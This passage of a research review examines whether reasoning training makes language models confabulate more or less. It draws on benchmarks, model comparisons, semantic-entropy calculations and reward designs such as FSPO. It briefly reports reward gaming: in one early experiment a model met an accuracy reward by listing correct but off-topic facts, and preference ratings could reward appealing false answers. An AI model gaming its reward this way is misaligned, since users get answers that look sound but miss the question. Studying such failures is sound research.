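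Better confidence estimates could reduce confabulation if a model used them to decide when to abstain. But the model did no reasoning when Podolak and Verma sampled the ten answers for semantic entropy, so their experiment doesn't show whether reasoning makes repeated answers agree.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found larger gains in factual accuracy in *Thinking to Recall*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so the stored knowledge is the same in both conditions. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of difficult questions with short factual answers, and from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates. The models had no access to search.

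With reasoning on, all three models were more likely to give at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts. For Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA-Verified, that chance nearly doubled. Most of the questions needed only one fact, and reasoning did not help more on the few that needed several steps, so the models were probably retrieving facts rather than deriving them.

Gekhman and colleagues found two ways a reasoning chain helps. First, writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

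The second is that related facts make the right answer easier to retrieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from its reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. It again answered correctly, but it named the seventh king when given meaningless text of similar length instead.

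Recalling facts while reasoning can also spread errors. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains whose recalled facts were all correct reached the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those containing at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained among chains written for the same question. If different chains invent different facts, reasoning could keep the final answers inconsistent with one another.

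The chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts is also a poor measure of convergence, because a model that gives many different answers has more chances to be right. The best evidence on consistency comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked about each fact in several ways and collected eight answers per question at temperature 1, without search. They used the share of right answers to each question to estimate whether eight more attempts would probably produce at least a given number of right ones.

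For all the models in this analysis, reasoning increased the number of questions likely to get at least one right answer in eight. The results differed when the researchers required nearly all eight to be right:

- Six models from the GPT-5 and Gemini families, all trained to reason, met this stricter standard on more questions with reasoning than without it.
- GPT-4.1, which had no such training and reasoned only because of a prompt, improved modestly.
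- Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, also reasoning because of a prompt, met it on fewer questions.

Writing out steps seems to make some models' answers vary more, while reasoning training may teach a model to use those steps to settle on the right answer. Calderon and colleagues caution that the model families also differ in size, data and other training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

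The study did not measure semantic entropy, but its results put limits on it. If a model goes from five right answers out of eight on a question to seven, its discrete semantic entropy falls from at least 0.66 nats to 0.38. If it goes from giving the same wrong answer eight times to giving it six times and the right answer twice, entropy rises from zero to 0.56 nats, and it rises further if the wrong answers differ. Reasoning can therefore make a model's answers more varied while making them more accurate. For models that already answer most questions correctly, the first kind of change is probably more common, so their average entropy probably fell.

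Calderon and colleagues also separated facts that a model had stored from facts that it had not, counting a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They counted a fact as known if the model answered each of four questions about it correctly in most samples. Some of these questions reversed the relationship, such as asking for a band's bassist and then for the bassist's band. When models trained to reason did so, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not otherwise recall, but less than 20% of those they had not stored.

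By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Reasoning helped more with obscure facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for those from the most-visited. These results suggest that many apparent gaps in knowledge are failures of retrieval, which reasoning can repair. Private birthdays and other facts that rarely appear in training data are less likely to be stored, so reasoning probably helps much less with them.

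Training on mathematics and code may not teach a model the best way to retrieve facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction slightly improved factual recall, for example by 1.1% on TriviaQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions for GPT-OSS-20B. It did not help on MATH, where three models did worse. The improvement in recall suggests that the models had not already been reasoning about facts as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt also found that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable factual answers can improve recall.

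The published stages of *DeepSeek-R1* show training more directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart. R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning, and the other rows follow the development of the final model.

| Version | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 30.3% | 66.4% |
| Dev1, fine-tuned on thousands of example chains | 17.8% | 58.8% |
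| Dev2, after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 28.2% | 64.2% |
| Dev3, after fine-tuning on reasoning and other data | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| R1, after a final round of reinforcement learning | 30.1% | 63.7% |

Both rounds of reinforcement learning raised the SimpleQA score, the first by 10.4 percentage points and the second by 5.2. The first round is the better test of reasoning training because it concentrated on reasoning, whereas the second also rewarded helpfulness and safety. Part of the first round's gain may have been a recovery, since the small set of examples used for Dev1 had also weakened the model's mathematics. The Chinese SimpleQA score rose in the first round but fell by 3.2 points in the second.

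These scores count only correct answers and don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so a model could raise its score by guessing more often. They also don't measure how much the answers varied, and reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less varied without making them more accurate.

### Developers' comparisons of successive models

Developers often report that their newest reasoning models hallucinate less. The table gives figures for OpenAI's models, taken from CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*, AIGazine and The Next Web (2026). The tests differ between rows, so only the two percentages within a row are comparable.

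| Earlier and later model | Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Incorrect claims | 12.9% | 9.6% | CCStartup |
| o4-mini, GPT-5 Thinking Mini | Hallucinations on SimpleQA | about 75% | about 26% | The Day After AI |
| GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | AIGazine |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking | Incorrect claims | 1.5% | 0.8% | AIGazine |
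| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Hallucination rate | 12.2% | 4.2% | The Next Web |

The figures fall overall, although GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor. None of them measures whether a model repeats the same false claim when asked again. A fall could come from fewer confabulations, fewer consistent errors or, on SimpleQA, more abstentions.

Web search complicates the comparison, because a model that can look up a fact does not need to recall it. In the GPT-5.2 tests, the AI model that graded the answers had web access, which helps it check claims but gives the tested model no new information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI does not say whether either model could search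 the web.

Astra's advantage was especially large at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning before each answer is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. However, Sol may have had more room to improve at those settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement attributes the new model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, any of which could have reduced false claims.

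OpenAI's fast-response models have improved too. According to OpenAI figures cited in Claimer's *Public evidence library*, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance. Because these models are designed to answer quickly, the drop suggests that developers can reduce hallucination substantially without long chains of thought.

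Anthropic's results have a similar problem. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card, Claude Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. But Anthropic had explicitly trained the model to be more honest and hallucinate less, including by teaching it not to guess when its confidence is low. The improvement may have come more from that training than from better reasoning.

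Models in a comparison can also use different amounts of reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch scores for Astra were its highest at any effort setting, and that two Stanford researchers criticised the system card for not always explaining its tests properly. A fairer comparison would report each model's false claims at the same reasoning budget, with search switched off for both.

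## The case that reasoning training increases confabulation

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which gave more false answers in the company's own tests than its earlier reasoning model o1. OpenAI (2025) published the results in the models' system card, a document about their safety tests. The tests were SimpleQA and PersonQA, the latter a set of questions about people based on public facts. The "neither" rows below are calculated from the published figures and probably mostly represent questions the models declined to answer.

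| Test and result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA, neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA, neither | 9% | 0% | 1% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its smaller size, since smaller models know less about the world. It said that o3 makes more claims overall, so it produces more right claims and more wrong ones. The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Of the answers o3 gave, 64% were right, compared with 75% of o1's, perhaps because o3 attempted hard questions that o1 declined.

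However, all three models had reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. OpenAI gave no details of how o3's training differed from o1's and wrote that more research was needed to explain the results. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that OpenAI seemed to have published nothing else about PersonQA, and doubted that the rise deserved dozens of headlines. OpenAI also didn't report whether the wrong answers changed from sample to sample, so some of them may have been consistent errors. It has since replaced both models with the GPT-5 and GPT-6 families, for which it generally reports lower hallucination rates.

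### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model and an ordinary model built from the same base make a better comparison. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are such a pair, and three research teams compared them on different tests:

- Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, asked short factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA.
- Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, a Chinese benchmark called HalluQA, and part of HaluEval, in which a model picks the true answer from two candidates.
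- Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, checked the claims in long answers, such as biographies, to six sets of prompts.

Higher figures are better in every row of the table.

| Test | Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Right answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA | Right answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% |
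| HalluQA | Truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval | Right choices | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| Six long-form tests | Claims supported by web search | 55.0% | 44.7% |

R1 was better at recalling short facts but worse on the other tests. The results for misconceptions are weak evidence about confabulation, because a model that has learned a popular falsehood may repeat it in every sample. Unsupported details in a biography are more likely to be arbitrary, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether those details changed when the model wrote the biography again.

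Li and Ng compared six pairs of models and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more across three benchmarks. But four of the six reasoning models were distilled versions of R1, with no reinforcement learning of their own. The paper also gives scores for GPT-4o and o1, and in that comparison the reasoning model, o1, did better on all three benchmarks, scoring 62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA, 70.2% against 62.6% on HaluEval and 56.0% against 53.1% on HalluQA.

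Some of the HaluEval scores are also suspiciously low. Random guessing would score about 50%, but the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model scored 11.6%. The model may have systematically preferred false answers, or it may often have failed to give an answer that the grading software could read, which would not be a hallucination.

Chen and colleagues found a larger drop for another pair of models, with the share of supported claims falling from 51.4% for Qwen2.5 32B to 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ 32B. They used a language model to extract factual claims from each answer, searched Google for evidence, and had another model judge whether the evidence supported each claim.

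QwQ also wrote more, averaging 27.3 supported claims per answer against 21.9 for Qwen2.5. The published averages imply that unsupported claims rose much faster, from roughly 21 per answer to 44. OpenAI's explanation for o3 therefore seems to apply to QwQ too. It doesn't fit R1, which made fewer supported claims than V3 (27.0 against 30.7) and, by the same rough calculation, more unsupported ones.

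When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which answers were more helpful, it chose QwQ's over Qwen2.5's 68% of the time and R1's over V3's 55% of the time. A developer who relied only on such ratings could train a model to write appealing answers that contain more false claims.

### Complete and partial training

Yao and colleagues suspected that the effect depended on how developers had trained each model. Many developers fine-tune a model on examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning, while others use only one of these stages. The researchers compared twelve reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, including the seven below. Each cell gives the ordinary model's accuracy, then the reasoning model's.

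| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1 32B | Both stages | 8.4%, 9.0% | 68.1%, 70.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | Both stages | 5.8%, 6.7% | 61.1%, 65.1% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9%, 1.8% | 45.4%, 15.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen 32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7%, 5.9% | 64.1%, 58.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Fine-tuning only | 7.2%, 3.9% | 63.2%, 47.2% |
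| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | Fine-tuning only | 21.9%, 16.9% | 74.1%, 75.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | Fine-tuning only | 7.8%, 5.2% | 60.6%, 62.3% |

All four models with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were more accurate than their counterparts on both tests, but the gains were small, from 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The three models with only reinforcement learning all did worse on TriviaQA. The five with only fine-tuning each had lower average accuracy across the two tests, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. This may partly explain Li and Ng's results, since most of their reasoning models had only fine-tuning.

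Some of the comparisons are weaker than others. Yao and colleagues compared Qwen3 32B with the same model with reasoning switched off, which tests the effect of reasoning before answering, not the effect of reasoning training. They compared the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4-Z1 with a related assistant because the developer had not released the model that GLM-4-Z1 was trained from. They didn't train any models themselves, so differences in training data could explain some of the results.

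Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, because a model can fail to answer without stating anything false. When the researchers asked DeepMath-Zero, a model with only reinforcement learning, about a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, it repeated nearly the same invented quotation until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. This flaw, which they call repetition, appeared in 15% to 18% of DeepMath-Zero's errors and about 6% of GLM-4-Z1 32B's.

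In another kind of failure, the final answer doesn't match the reasoning. For example, a distilled Qwen model concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz band, then named Fred Hager in its answer. Such mismatches accounted for less than 5% of errors in every model tested. Most wrong answers showed neither kind of failure.

Yao and colleagues asked some of the models each TriviaQA question ten times. They took the most common answer and measured confidence as the share of samples that agreed with it. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1 32B, which had both training stages, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3 14B.

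The researchers didn't report how much the answers agreed, but adding the calibration error to the accuracy gives a rough estimate if the models were overconfident throughout. On that assumption, agreement fell from about 66% to 50% for DeepMath-Zero, rose from 72% to 81% for Qwen3 14B, and stayed at about 83% for GLM-4-Z1 32B.

These estimates use the accuracy of single answers instead of the most common answers, so they could be several points off. Still, they suggest that partial training can harm calibration in two ways. DeepMath-Zero's answers probably became more scattered as its accuracy fell. Qwen3 14B's answers may have become more consistent, which would lower its semantic entropy, while its accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed.

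### Questions about things that do not exist

A wrong answer to an ordinary question may mean that a model never stored the fact or that it failed to recall it. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided this ambiguity in *PHANTOMBENCH* by asking about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names and technical terms, then discarded any result that appeared in 2.6 trillion tokens of text. This left 62,411 invented concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash".

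Some prompts asked whether a concept existed, while others assumed it did and asked for its meaning, date or location. Jung and Gonen counted a response as a hallucination if it treated the concept as real without enough caution. For instance, when asked where the Delta Air train crash happened, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York.

A study of 23 models concluded that reasoning models hallucinated more than others. The table gives hallucination rates for two of the prompt types on invented technical terms. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, is shown at its low reasoning setting.

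| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked for a place connected with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low | 4% | 73% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 9% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 31% |

The two reasoning models usually recognised that a term was not real when asked directly, but often invented a role for it when the question assumed it was real. This supports the idea that a model trained to produce an answer will accept a false premise instead of questioning it.

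But Jung and Gonen did not compare either model with an otherwise similar one that lacked reasoning training. Gemma 3 12B had no such training and did worse than both, while Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason and did better than both on the place questions. Differences between model families therefore seem to matter at least as much as reasoning training.

GPT-OSS 20B appeared to improve with more reasoning. Its hallucination rate on the place questions fell from 73% at low effort to 44% at medium effort. However, Jung and Gonen counted only responses that finished within the token limit, and only about a quarter of the medium-effort responses to those questions did. The model may have finished mainly on the easier questions. On the existence questions, where 98% of responses finished, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.4%.

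Details that a model invents about a made-up concept are likely to be confabulations, since nothing in the training data favours one date or place over another. The model could still give the same details each time if part of the concept's name suggests a particular answer. Jung and Gonen report how often the models answered, but not whether the details stayed the same.

They also found that models behaved similarly towards invented concepts and real but rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, concept type and question, abstention rates for invented and rare concepts correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common concepts. The benchmark is therefore probably a useful guide to how models handle obscure facts.

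### Reasoning budgets in simulated worlds

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces false statements when a model doesn't need to recall any facts. It gave each model a description of a simulated world and asked questions whose answers a program could calculate. One part of the benchmark uses grids of rooms, objects and hazards, with questions such as how many blue balls are visible or which squares rising water will have covered a few steps later.

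The table gives the percentage of false answers about the grid worlds at different reasoning budgets.

| Model and questions | None | Low | Medium | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all questions | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all questions | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.5, cause and effect | 24.5% | 25.9% | 25.3% | 24.7% | not tested |
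| Claude Sonnet 4.6, cause and effect | 19.7% | 25.0% | 24.0% | 25.9% | 27.1% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse overall. Most of Sonnet's decline came from questions about cause and effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that these questions require a model to simulate several future states, so a longer chain of reasoning gives it more chances to invent a plausible but false one.

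That explanation doesn't fit the chess results. Predicting the position after a series of moves also requires simulation, but reasoning reduced GPT-5.5's errors on such questions from 43% to 1%. Across all chess questions, its error rate fell from 48.3% to 0.3%, and Sonnet's fell from 39.7% to 19.8%. Reasoning also helped both models answer questions about long records of computer commands, with Sonnet's error rate falling from 20.8% without reasoning to 13.8% at the maximum reasoning budget.

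Something about the grid worlds may therefore have caused the problem. Some of the cause-and-effect levels contain notice boards with false information, and models often trusted a notice over what they had observed. Even accurate notices could increase errors. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 got 42.0% of questions wrong with a correct notice board and 28.4% wrong without it. A model that reasons for longer may give such text more weight, although the researchers did not test this.

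The benefits in the other two settings may also be somewhat exaggerated. Models without reasoning could write only 256 tokens, while reasoning models had about 16,000, so part of the improvement could come from having more room to work through the question.

The experiment varied the reasoning budget while each model's training stayed the same, so it doesn't test the effect of reasoning training. Liu and colleagues also set the temperature to zero where they could and scored whether answers were false, not whether they varied. Their results are good evidence that longer reasoning doesn't always correct mistakes, but they don't show that it makes answers less consistent.

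### How reasoning training could produce false answers

The most common explanation is that developers reward only the final answer. In the simplest version, the model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it loses no reward for a false step if the final answer is right, and a wrong guess scores the same as abstaining. Li and Ng give three mathematical arguments for why such rewards might lead to hallucination.

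Their first argument is that the training signal is very noisy on hard questions. Let p be the probability that the model answers correctly, and let g be the change that a correct answer makes to the model's parameters. Wrong answers make no change, so:

Average change = p × g

Variance of the change = p(1 − p) × g²

Li and Ng describe this variance as extremely high when p is small. The variance itself shrinks as p approaches zero, but it grows relative to the square of the average. That ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right 1% of the time. When p is small, most attempts therefore teach the model nothing, and an occasional success changes it a lot.

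Methods that compare several attempts at the same question have a similar problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 16 independent attempts will all fail 85% of the time. When they all fail, none scores above the group's average, so the model has no better attempt to learn from.

The second argument is that a model must keep trying varied answers to find the ones that earn a reward. Its entropy therefore can't fall too low during training, and high entropy makes false answers more likely. The third is that a model can get stuck on a wrong answer. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, it never earns a reward or receives a signal to change.

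The second and third arguments have opposite implications for semantic entropy. A model that keeps exploring will give scattered wrong answers, which are confabulations, while one that gets stuck will repeat the same wrong answer, with a semantic entropy of zero. So even if both arguments are right, we can't tell from them whether reasoning training raises or lowers semantic entropy overall.

The second argument is also weaker than it looks, because it describes what training needs to find right answers, and real training can stop exploring too early. All three arguments concern the questions used in training, which are mostly about mathematics and code. They explain why a model would invent a date or a biography only if its habits carry over to questions about such facts.

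A second explanation is that a model can build on an early mistake in a long chain of reasoning. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly but R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. Gekhman and colleagues likewise found that chains containing a false fact were less likely to reach the right answer.

An early error in a reasoning chain could make a model's answers either more or less varied. If the model has wrongly learned that a politician was born in Lyon, most of its chains may go on to name the same Lyon school. If it has not learned any birthplace for the politician, separate chains may begin with different cities and end with different schools. Each chain would look coherent in both cases, but only the second case would produce high semantic entropy.

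The third explanation is that reasoning models write longer answers with more claims, which would raise the number of false claims even if each claim were as reliable as before. But length alone can't explain why the share of supported claims fell in both pairs that Chen and colleagues tested. The extra claims must have been less reliable than the rest, or the models must have become less accurate in general.

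### Training with rewards for factual accuracy

If the reward is the problem, a different reward should reduce false claims. Li and Ng tested this with Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), which gives the model a point for a correct final answer and also scores each sentence of its reasoning against relevant Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward.

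FSPO also treats sentences within the same response differently. When a response does well, ordinary training makes all of it more likely, including any false statements, whereas FSPO makes the contradicted sentences less likely. When a response does badly, FSPO makes the supported sentences more likely.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 factual questions with supporting passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HaluQA, and the share of correct choices on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. The model's score on the mathematics word problems in GSM8K rose from 65.2% to 89.5%.

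The same algorithm with rewards only for final answers did worse on HaluEval throughout training, even though it used the same starting model and questions. This is better evidence for the first explanation than the comparisons between released models, because the reward was the main difference. The result still concerns how often the model was wrong. Li and Ng evaluated the models at temperature 1 but did not report how much repeated answers varied.

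Chen and colleagues designed a reward for long answers, where no single final answer exists to check. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own most accurate responses, each with a chain of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning. The full reward has three parts:

Reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

Here T is the number of factual claims in the answer and F is the number supported by web search. B is 1 if another model rates the answer higher than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights on detail and relevance.

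Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero but also discourages very short answers. A single correct claim scores 0.5 on the first part of the reward, while 50 correct claims score 0.98.

They included the preference test because a model can score well on accuracy and detail without answering the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said little else about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

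The table shows how different rewards affected the answers, averaged over the six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
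| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Every version made fewer unsupported claims and more supported ones than the original model. The main model was trained with the reward for accuracy and relevance, and GPT-4o chose its answers most often. Rewarding accuracy and detail produced the highest share of supported claims, but GPT-4o chose those answers least often because many of the extra facts had little to do with the question.

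These results count against the view that reasoning training necessarily makes models less truthful. But they don't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because Chen and colleagues didn't use the same reward to train a version without reasoning. They also checked the claims automatically, without human review.

After training, the main model made about half as many unsupported claims, but the reason matters for semantic entropy. The model may have learned to leave out uncertain details, which would remove many of the claims that vary between samples. It may also have become better at recalling correct details. Chen and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by sampling several answers to each prompt before and after training, then checking which claims had disappeared and whether the remaining ones agreed.

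## Whether lower semantic entropy means fewer false answers

Larger models often answer more consistently, and so do some models after reasoning training. But training can lower semantic entropy either by teaching a model the right answer or by making it give one answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is right, so lower entropy alone is not good evidence of fewer false answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions five times each, before and after further training.

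| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same right answer five times | 70 | 75 |
| Questions with five different wrong answers | 20 | 5 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer five times | 10 | 20 |
| Average semantic entropy | 0.32 nats | 0.08 nats |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 10 of 80 | 20 of 95 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, average entropy falls by three-quarters, and confabulations fall from 20 to 5. But the model may have learned the right answer to only five of the 15 questions it no longer confabulates on, and settled on a single wrong answer to each of the other ten. Consistent errors, which resampling cannot reveal, have doubled from 10 to 20.

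A user who discards every answer that changes between samples would keep 80 answers before the training, 12.5% of them wrong, and 95 after it, 21% of them wrong. The AUROC also falls because a larger share of the errors are consistent. A scattered error always has higher entropy than a right answer, but a consistent error ties with a right answer, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (20 + 10/2)/30 = 0.83 before training and (5 + 20/2)/25 = 0.60 after it.

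### How training concentrates answers

Reinforcement learning shifts probability from other outputs to those that earn a reward. If the reward doesn't depend on an answer key, this tends to favour whichever answer is already most likely. A simple model of the effect is to square the probability of each candidate answer and rescale, as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 does to token probabilities.

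| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 nats |
| Sharpened once | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 0.85 nats |
| Sharpened twice | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.45 nats |
| Sharpened three times | 98.3% | 1.7% | under 0.1% | 0.09 nats |

The model's accuracy on this question rises from 50% to 98% if A is correct and falls from 30% to less than 2% if B is correct, although the entropy falls by the same amount in both cases.

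An answer key can prevent the second outcome. If training rewards only B, B becomes more likely as long as the model sometimes samples it, and entropy eventually falls because the model has learned the right answer. But the key covers only the training questions, so on other questions the model may still concentrate its probability on one answer without any check on whether it is correct.

Researchers call an extreme version of this "entropy collapse". In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe models that become nearly deterministic early in reinforcement learning and then write almost identical responses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a standard algorithm and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. The average accuracy of a single answer rose from 21.3% to 44.2%, but the accuracy of the most common answer rose only from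 39.9% to 48.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the model more reliably giving answers it already favoured.

In the clearest case, the AIME 2024 competition, the model's most common answer was right on 30.0% of questions both before and after training, while the accuracy of single answers rose from 11.0% to 21.5%. The paper doesn't report whether wrong answers to the other 70% also converged, as they would if training had only sharpened the distribution of answers.

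Part of the fall in entropy comes from tokens that the model had already mastered. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied tokens that the model already gave a probability of at least 99% in rewarded responses. Training on these tokens makes them even more likely. In three Qwen3 models, token entropy fell during ordinary training but rose when the researchers left these tokens out. A drop in token entropy during reinforcement learning is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

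Developers can also try to slow the collapse. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) computed the semantic entropy of a model's final answers to each training question, then trained the model on the low-entropy questions first. They also limited how far training could change tokens the model was already nearly certain about. The method kept more variety and improved reasoning scores, which suggests that the lowest possible entropy is not the best target even for accuracy.

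Entropy can fall even when no answer is false. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They sampled 50 responses to each prompt at temperature 1 from both the base and instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned model covered fewer distinct topics for all eight prompts, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the responses.

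The instruction-tuned model also seems to select a topic before generating its first token. When the researchers started its response with a few words about a topic they had chosen, such as haggis, its token entropy over the rest of the response was higher than when the prompt specified that topic. The base model showed the reverse pattern. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's stored representation of the open prompt with that of a prompt about a specific topic. The model could then wrongly attribute the start of its answer to someone else.

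These topic experiments covered only one older model and eight simple open prompts. But they show that further training can lower semantic entropy substantially even when there are no errors to remove.

### Rewarding confidence without an answer key

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with RENT (Reinforcement Learning via Entropy Minimization), which rewards a response only for low average token entropy, whether or not the answer is right. A model can also score higher by learning to present its answer in the required format, so they trained another version that was rewarded only for correct formatting. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B.

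| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward only | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC, competition mathematics | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME, harder competition mathematics | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

RENT raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the format reward. Random rewards raised it by 2.6 points, so about a third of RENT's gain may have had little to do with confidence. The rest is good evidence that lowering entropy can reduce errors.

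On every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, though without seeing the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate test questions, RENT beat the format reward for only three of the six models. Mistral 7B gained the most, scoring 49.2% with RENT and 39.3% with the format reward.

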